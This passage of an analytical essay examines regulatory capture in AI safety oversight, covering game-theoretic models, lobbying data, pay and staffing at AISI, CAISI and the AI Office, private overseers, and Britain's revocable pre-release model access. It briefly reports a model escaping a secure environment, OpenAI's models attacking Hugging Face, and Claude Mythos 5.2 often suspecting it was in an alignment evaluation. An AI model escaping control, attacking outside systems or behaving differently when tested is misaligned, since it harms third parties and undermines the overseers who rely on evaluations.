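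Making findings hard to hide reduces both the developer's offer and the official's willingness to accept it. Suppose a hidden finding has a probability q of coming out anyway, through a leak, a second tester or an accident, and the official then pays a penalty F. The developer would lose R in that event whatever it had paid, so silence is worth only (1 − q)R to it. The condition becomes:

s ≥ k(1 − q)R − qF

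If k is still 0.1, the penalty is $1 million, and a hidden finding has a 90% chance of coming out, then honest reporting needs to be worth only $100,000. Telling more people also helps. If five officials know about a finding and any of them could report it, the developer must satisfy all five out of the same $100 million, so honest reporting needs to be worth $2 million to each.

Threats are harder to guard against because a company that warns an agency of lawsuits or budget cuts spends little if the warning works. R therefore does not limit the harm the company can threaten. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears retaliation.

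Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. A developer can pay an official to withhold a finding, but a rival or safety group that wants it published gains nothing by paying, because an honest official would publish it anyway. The summary of their working paper, *The politics of government decision-making*, contrasts this with a theory in which the group willing to pay the most captures regulation.

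The figures in these examples are invented, and k is nearly impossible to observe. The condition also applies only to an official who has a finding and considers hiding it. It does not cover a tester who never looked hard, or one who has worked with developers for so long that the developers' view of a risk seems obviously right. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the second problem cultural capture, which requires no payment. Carpenter and Moss think mathematical models like Laffont and Tirole's have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most in public debate.

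### A standard of proof

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, the shift toward the industry's interest must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must have intended it and acted to cause it. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- Describe the public interest in a way that others could challenge and show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
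- Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a rule does not prove that it did. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence of industry influence to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The argument makes the son a suspect but would not convict him.

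Carpenter and Moss's historical example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission enforcing the act to side increasingly with the railways as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it proves only that Olney predicted capture. The strongest American case they know of is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they think the proof that the airlines caused the policy is incomplete.

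The removal of audits from SB 53 meets the first two parts of this standard. The working group's recommendation of independent evaluation serves as an account of the public interest that critics can dispute, and the bill then moved away from it. But public records do not show how much business groups' opposition contributed to the removal.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error. The balance may be different for AI laws, because governors' staff and companies negotiate in private and publish few of their drafts. This makes the third part of the standard hard to prove even when it is met. Failing to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that it did not happen.

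They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it completely. For example, suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would have prevented $10 billion of harm, but prevents only $6 billion after lobbying. That rule would be weakly captured and still worth keeping.

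The direction of the influence also matters. Stigler worried about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. Their examples include preemption, as when two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federally chartered institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an agency is more likely to count as capture than deregulation by elected legislators, because voters have less chance to approve or reject an agency's decisions. By that reasoning, the FTC's draft statement on state AI laws deserves more suspicion than the ten-year moratorium did, although neither is proof of capture.

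### Interviews and news reports

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts. They asked what outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how. The table lists the channels the experts named most often.

| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
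| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting here means steering discussion toward some problems and away from others, or supplying the standards and measurements that regulators adopt by default. Academic capture means directing research agendas or promoting particular researchers. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation or weak regulation, both of which would be corrosive capture, or to regulation that favoured some goals over others.

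The counts measure how many interviewees thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. A channel that outsiders cannot see, such as a private promise of a job, would score low even if it were the most effective. The sample is small, so one person's answer changes a share by six percentage points. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports to measure industry influence. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and searched for them in 100 articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations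 over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Eleven articles contained none.

Two coders read each article separately. They agreed on all the mechanisms for 21 articles, on some for 44 and on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a normal procedure for categories that need judgement, but with so little initial agreement, another team could easily have reached a different total.

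The results also depended heavily on which articles were studied. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum and 3% of the Reuters stories, while moves between government and companies appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. Forum members had chosen their articles because they concerned regulation and capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage. The Reuters stories averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. This increase could reflect growing influence, a change in what Reuters chose to report, or the subjects of one summit.

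Many of the 249 instances would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The second most common category, after attempts to shape public discussion, was evasion of existing law, in which companies break laws rather than change them, for example by disregarding copyright or privacy rules. Another code covers officials who repeat an industry argument, which they may do because a company persuaded them or because they already believed it.

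Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, but they still urge policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. Their data support the weaker conclusion that news stories about AI regulation very often describe companies trying to influence it or resisting existing law.

### Comments to federal agencies

Companies might also capture regulators by supplying most of the technical information that regulators use. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to ten federal agencies in response to 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract and classify the sources that each comment cited.

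Comments from businesses introduced less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that businesses flood agencies with evidence through public comments alone. But a citation count does not measure how persuasive a comment was, and a company can try to influence an agency privately without writing a public comment.

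Tran and colleagues also review research on whether comments change rules. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-workers found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, probably to protect the rule in court. Studies that compared large numbers of comments with final rules by computer found weak associations at best.

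These studies compare requests with outcomes, which neither the interviews nor the news analysis did. The same approach would be difficult for AI because there are so few rules. If lobbying cut the chance that an agency adopts a strict rule from 50% to 48%, a study would need about 9,800 rules that companies had lobbied against, and as many that they had not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 20 rules in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. Yet the two-point cut would be worth $2 million to a company that stood to lose $100 million from the rule, so lobbying can be a sensible investment even when its effect is too small for researchers to detect.

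### Lobbying disclosures

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $1.25 million for the chipmaker Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million, according to Fortune (2026).

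Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's figures imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while The Next Web's add up to $4.42 million. The two sources probably count different things, so their figures do not form a single series.

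Larger technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Its total also covers lobbying on privacy, trade and online safety, and does not separate these from AI. *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) measures spending by subject instead of by company, and estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

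These totals do not show what the companies asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying, but a company can lobby for or against a safety standard. Anthropic has publicly supported mandatory testing and outspent OpenAI, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, oversimplified when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

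Rising spending is also weak evidence of rising influence. Companies lobby more when legislators threaten to regulate them, and members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, by a count that POGO cites. The strictest proposals may attract the most money, so a researcher who compared spending with outcomes could find that heavily lobbied bills were stricter than others, even if lobbying had weakened every one of them. Federal disclosures also leave out state lobbying and election spending.

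### Whether safety rules protect large developers

Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out new rivals. This suggests that large AI developers may support safety rules because smaller companies cannot afford to comply. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, made the same argument: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

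In other industries, the cost of complying with regulation has weighed more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market. Small companies are at a disadvantage because some compliance costs are fixed. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

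Regulators' dependence on companies for expertise adds to the concern about capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because the dominant technology companies that can advise them have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites capture as one reason not to create a central AI regulator. It adds that the danger also comes from outside the AI industry, since lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies may lose business to AI and could press a regulator to hold it back.

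The California and New York laws exempt start-ups from their main duties, which weakens the argument that safety rules protect large developers. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is also unlikely to abandon it over another $5 million. If large developers expected safety rules to protect them, most should have supported SB 1047, but most opposed it. Moss and Carpenter conclude in their book that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

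The narrower suspicion that SB 53 favored Anthropic over other large developers is harder to dismiss. Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law required one, so complying may have cost it less than it cost a rival with weaker safety practices. Any such advantage may be small, because other large developers were also publishing frameworks voluntarily. Export controls on chips could benefit Anthropic more directly by restricting its Chinese competitors, as import quotas protected American oil producers, but they also have a national-security justification that does not depend on Anthropic's profits.

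The specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motive than whether it supports regulation in general. A developer that wants to keep out small rivals should favour low thresholds and duties with high fixed costs, such as a licence for every new model. A developer that wants weak rules should favour narrow definitions and oppose outside audits. Anthropic supported SB 53 with its $500 million exemption, which is not what one would expect from a company that wants to burden start-ups. However, it may have accepted the exemption to get a law passed, and only its private correspondence with legislators could settle that.

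A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. Drug approval favours them, but it also keeps ineffective and dangerous drugs off the market. If AI testing rules had the same effect, legislators could keep them but exempt small developers or pay for their tests.

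## Pay, staff and expertise in government testing bodies

Testing a frontier model takes people who know how such models work, and the companies that build them pay these specialists very well. Three public bodies compete for the same people. AISI and CAISI test models for the British and American governments, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. A body that can hire fewer specialists has to rely more on what developers tell it.

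### Money and people

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary, benefits, office space and equipment, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A staff of 25 would leave $3.75 million for computing and outside help. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together would spend as much as CAISI's yearly budget on federal lobbying in about four months.

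The British government had not planned to increase AISI's budget. DSIT (2025), the science ministry that then housed the institute, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million without saying what period it covers (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that sum to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's budget. If the new money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year, or about 13 times CAISI's budget.

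CAISI's budget may rise too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. A company that expects governments to test its models may well prefer one competent federal tester to several state ones, so OpenAI's support doesn't necessarily mean it expects lenient treatment.

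On its website, the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, far more than anyone there earns, because the money also pays for computing, research grants, and policy and operations staff. If CAISI divided its money in the same way, $10 million would fund about 11 technical people. The figure of 40 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, unless other agencies lend CAISI staff and computers.

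AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares the machines with other researchers.

The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025. It enforces a law as well as assessing models, so many of its staff were lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Its headcount is therefore not comparable with AISI's count of technical staff.

### What the bodies pay

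The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, offered salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for people to attack the safeguards of AI models and find their weaknesses. The role is outside the pay framework that covers most of the British government's digital specialists. Part of the salary is a "technical allowance", which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605. The government also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base but not the allowance, or about £21,600 at that level.

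The allowance also holds total pay down. Another AI Security Institute advert gives the same total pay range for Level 4, £85,000 to £95,000, with a base salary £4,860 lower. An ordinary civil service pay rise may therefore reduce the allowance without raising total pay.

AISI's highest salary, £145,000, was about $195,000 at the October exchange rate, almost exactly the 2025 ceiling of $195,200 on most American federal salaries. Anthropic's 2025 adverts for researchers in San Francisco commonly started at a little over $300,000, excluding shares. AISI's highest salary was less than two-thirds of that starting figure, although salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but this was a rival's account of offers to a few people.

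| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million over an unstated period | $10 million a year | Draws on the Commission's budget |
| People | Over 100 technical staff | About 40 at most, at $250,000 each | Over 125 in 2025, not all technical |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 (2026) | Most federal pay capped at $195,200 (2025) | Pay scales shared by the EU institutions |
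| Who can take a technical job | Almost any nationality | Usually US citizens | Usually EU citizens |

Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, so an American or European body that can hire only citizens loses many candidates, whatever it pays. Britain's AI Security Institute sponsors visas for technical staff, but some of its jobs need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and usually ten for the highest level.

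### How the gap affects testing

AISI's careers page has at times listed no open technical roles, although low pay should produce vacancies. The institute may fill its posts easily, or its budget may leave none to fill. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, who helped design AI training that has reached more than 400 British civil servants, points to the wider problem that public bodies' spending and headcount on AI safety do not grow as fast as private AI research.

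CAISI's director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next one, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). AISI's leadership has been steadier, but it has had at least three directors since 2023. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, took over in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founding members, left the civil service in 2024 after two years (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). None of these departures proves that pay was the reason.

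Suppose a new tester needs six months to learn a testing body's tools and methods. If testers stay for two years on average, a quarter of testers' pay goes to people still learning, and a team of 40 has to replace 20 people a year. If they stay for four years, the share falls to an eighth and the team replaces 10 a year.

A dangerous model can look safe when testers lack money for computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice that anyone reading cyber test results should consider how much computing the testers used. The institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

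Detecting a rare capability can take many attempts and a lot of money. Suppose a model completes a hacking task once in every 100 attempts. Testers who make 10 attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. If each attempt costs $200, those tests cost $2,000, $20,000 and $60,000. Making 300 attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $12 million, more than CAISI receives in a year.

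A developer can run the longer test on its own computers. An agency that cannot afford to repeat the test has to rely on the developer's summary, which brings back the problem of hidden action because the agency cannot tell how hard the developer's testers tried.

### Moves between government and companies

Several people who built AISI came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion in September. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he took his first government job after ten years in AI, including time leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He joined mainly because he thought coordination was important and received too few resources. He has since left as chief scientist.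 The September advert also mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Others have taken roles with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Matt Clifford, the architect of the British government's AI strategy, took a role at Anthropic while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a possible conflict of interest. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford stepped down on 7 September, saying he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work, and that Onwurah thought questions remained. ARIA doesn't regulate AI companies, so the conflict was less serious than it would be for someone who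 tests their models.

The case for hiring from developers is that some knowledge is found only inside these companies. Someone who has run safety tests at one knows which tests staff shorten before a deadline, what an unusually clean result looks like and which records to ask for, details that published reports rarely contain. In the earlier example of an official reading a clean report, this person has the best chance of working out whether the search was thorough.

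The case against hiring testers from AI developers is partly about money. A researcher who could earn $500,000 at a developer and accepts $195,000 from the government for two years gives up $610,000. If government experience later adds $100,000 a year to that person's pay at a developer, recovering the loss takes about six years. A tester in that position has reason to stay on good terms with future employers. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a later job is one of the indirect favours a company can offer in return for an official's silence. Former employees may still own shares in their old company, or may have come to share its view of which risks are serious.

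Research on other agencies is divided on whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more lenient. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Lawyers who later took better-paid private jobs had mostly pursued their cases harder, although there were signs of leniency in some smaller groups. By contrast, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

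The difference may lie in what employers can see. A lawyer who wins a hard case in court shows private firms a skill they will pay for. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that few people review, so being strict builds no reputation, while being generous may win favor with a potential employer. Testers are in a similar position to the lawyer if they publish detailed results, and to the examiner if their results go only to the developer and a few officials. Publication could therefore make staff moves safer, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

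### Ways to close the gap

Higher pay is the most direct way to keep staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and departures fell. Pay was probably not the only cause, because the collapse in share prices had also reduced the number of private jobs for securities lawyers.

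AISI's allowance is a smaller version of the same policy, and it has attracted people from leading companies at salaries well below what developers pay. Matching developers' pay would cost much more, since paying 40 people $500,000 each would take $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. A government does not need to match developers exactly, because some specialists accept lower pay for work they think is important, but nobody has measured how many would accept each salary.

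Congress could also charge the industry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees for reviewing new medicines, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers. In return, it accepted deadlines for its decisions. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen from about 3% to about 5%, although the number of withdrawals was small.

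A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the conditions attached to the fees, not the fees themselves. Congress renews the arrangement every five years after the FDA negotiates with industry, so companies regularly have a chance to ask for new conditions.

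If five AI developers each paid $20 million a year, a testing body would receive $100 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fee would be 0.1% of revenue. Drug companies pay fees because they cannot sell a medicine without approval, but CAISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily, so a developer facing a $20 million bill could stop submitting them. The law would therefore need to require developers to take part in testing, or at least to pay whether or not they take part.

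Gifts from AI developers are a poor substitute for fees required by law. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The conflict of interest is small because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge the two companies. The same gift to AISI or CAISI would be dangerous, because a donor could decline to renew it after an unwelcome result, which a company could not do with a fee it owed by law.

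Governments can borrow people as well as hire them. AISI takes some staff on secondment, so they work there temporarily while another organisation still employs them. An American law from 1970 lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, but it doesn't cover companies. Staff borrowed from universities bring research skills and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they know less about how developers work, and that knowledge was the main reason for hiring from companies. Someone seconded from a developer would have it, but their salary and next job would depend on the company.

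Contractors are the other common solution. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI released through a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical work on testing models, slightly more than CAISI's annual budget at mid-2025 exchange rates. Contractors can assemble a team faster than the civil service can hire one, but the best ones often work for developers too. For example, Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. An agency also needs enough experts of its own to judge a contractor's work, so contractors can only supplement a competent staff.

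### Private overseers

Dean Ball proposed a larger change before he joined OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let private organisations do most of the oversight. A legislature would create a commission that could license several such organisations. Each would write its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join one, and which. Each organisation would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards.

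In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment and injures outsiders, which is close to what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore still have faced a tort claim over that attack even if an overseer had certified it.

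Ball argues that private bodies would know more about developers than a government agency can, because they could specialise and use better technology. They could also pay more, since nothing in the proposal ties them to civil service salaries. But the proposal adds another agent to the chain of delegation:

voters → legislators → commission → private overseer → developer

If every link passes on 80% of the public's aim, a chain of three links delivers 51% of it and a chain of four delivers 41%. The longer chain matches the shorter one only if its last two links together pass on 80%, or about 89% each. Private overseers might manage that if they understand developers much better than an agency with underpaid staff would. But the commission still has to recognise a bad overseer, and it would hire its own staff from the same market on a government budget. Ball suggests giving one of the commission's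 seats to the head of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

Developers would also have reason to pick the most lenient overseer. To counter this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke the licence of any overseer it finds negligent. Every client of that overseer would then lose its protection from lawsuits.

Suppose a developer values the protection at $200 million, and a lax overseer has four other clients, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster that ends the licence. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 19%, so joining costs the developer an expected $37 million. A careful company would choose that overseer only if the lighter rules saved it more than that.

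The threat of revoking an overseer's licence works less well if most developers use the same overseer. Revocation would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure, so a commission might hesitate. Companies that expect this would have less reason to avoid that overseer if it is lax, and each new client would make revocation more disruptive. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. Lesser penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, might be easier to use.

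To limit industry influence, Ball also suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the overseers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would leave fewer experts to hire, and a cap that is too tight would recreate the shortage that private overseers are supposed to solve.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Those auditors reported far more accurately, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

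An AI commission could assign overseers at random in the same way and pay them from a fee on all developers. Ball wants developers to choose their overseers because he expects competition to improve methods and hold down costs, and random assignment would lose much of that benefit. Developers could also refuse to join if they cannot pick their overseer, unless they value protection from lawsuits more than the choice. California's SB 813 has state-approved verifiers but no such protection, so it gives developers much less reason to join.

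## The UK AI Security Institute and access that can be withdrawn

AISI gets the models it tests from the companies that build them, and no British law obliges a company to hand one over. Without the companies' cooperation, it could have skilled staff and plenty of computing but no model to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and they think this arrangement has been under threat.

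Researchers at the AI Security Institute measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. They also try to break the safeguards developers put around their models, and study whether a model might escape its operators' control. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The institute reports weaknesses to the developers, who can repair them before release, and shares what it learns with Britain's national security agencies. It has no power to make a developer change a model or delay its release.

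### From Bletchley Park to regular testing

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary and left the details open. By spring 2024, Politico was reporting that AISI could not access some developers' models. Computer Weekly reports that the House of Commons science committee took up those reports. Research Professional News describes the committee's "major concern" about access to future models.

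The government that took office in July 2024 agreed with the committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A minister cannot simply close an institute that Parliament has established in law, but that status does not give the institute a right to test anything. The government said it aimed to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers.

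AISI's access to models improved in 2025 without a law requiring it. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how AISI's researchers had attacked their safeguards and reported weaknesses for them to fix. Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before its release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also let AISI test their latest models before release. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models AISI tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the same answer in March about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

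Ministers were more forthcoming when they had good news. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. When ministers disclose successes but not refusals, the public can learn which companies cooperate, but learns of a refusal only if the company or a newspaper reveals it.

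### The withdrawal and return of access in 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI. But on 8 July, Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said AISI had evaluated all of those companies' recent core models. He knew of no country outside the United States that had such access because of a statute. He called Britain's access "very tenuous" and attributed it to "capability, not statute".

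The US government had already shown how tenuous this access was in June, when it used export restrictions to bar foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks. The day before Narayan spoke, the Commons science committee cited those restrictions, and later limits on OpenAI's models, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

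Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a restricted group of partners. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not tested it, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Kelly cites the Financial Times, which found that the company had declined to submit the model although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners in the US and abroad. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

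On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official described the aim as securing American systems before partners received them.

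The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Reuters reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Narayan said publicly that AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

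AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Only part of this account comes from named people or organisations. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was limited to American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it, and Narayan announced that testing would continue. The accounts of the White House request, its origin and the reason for it all come from unnamed people. A British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg was also unnamed. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

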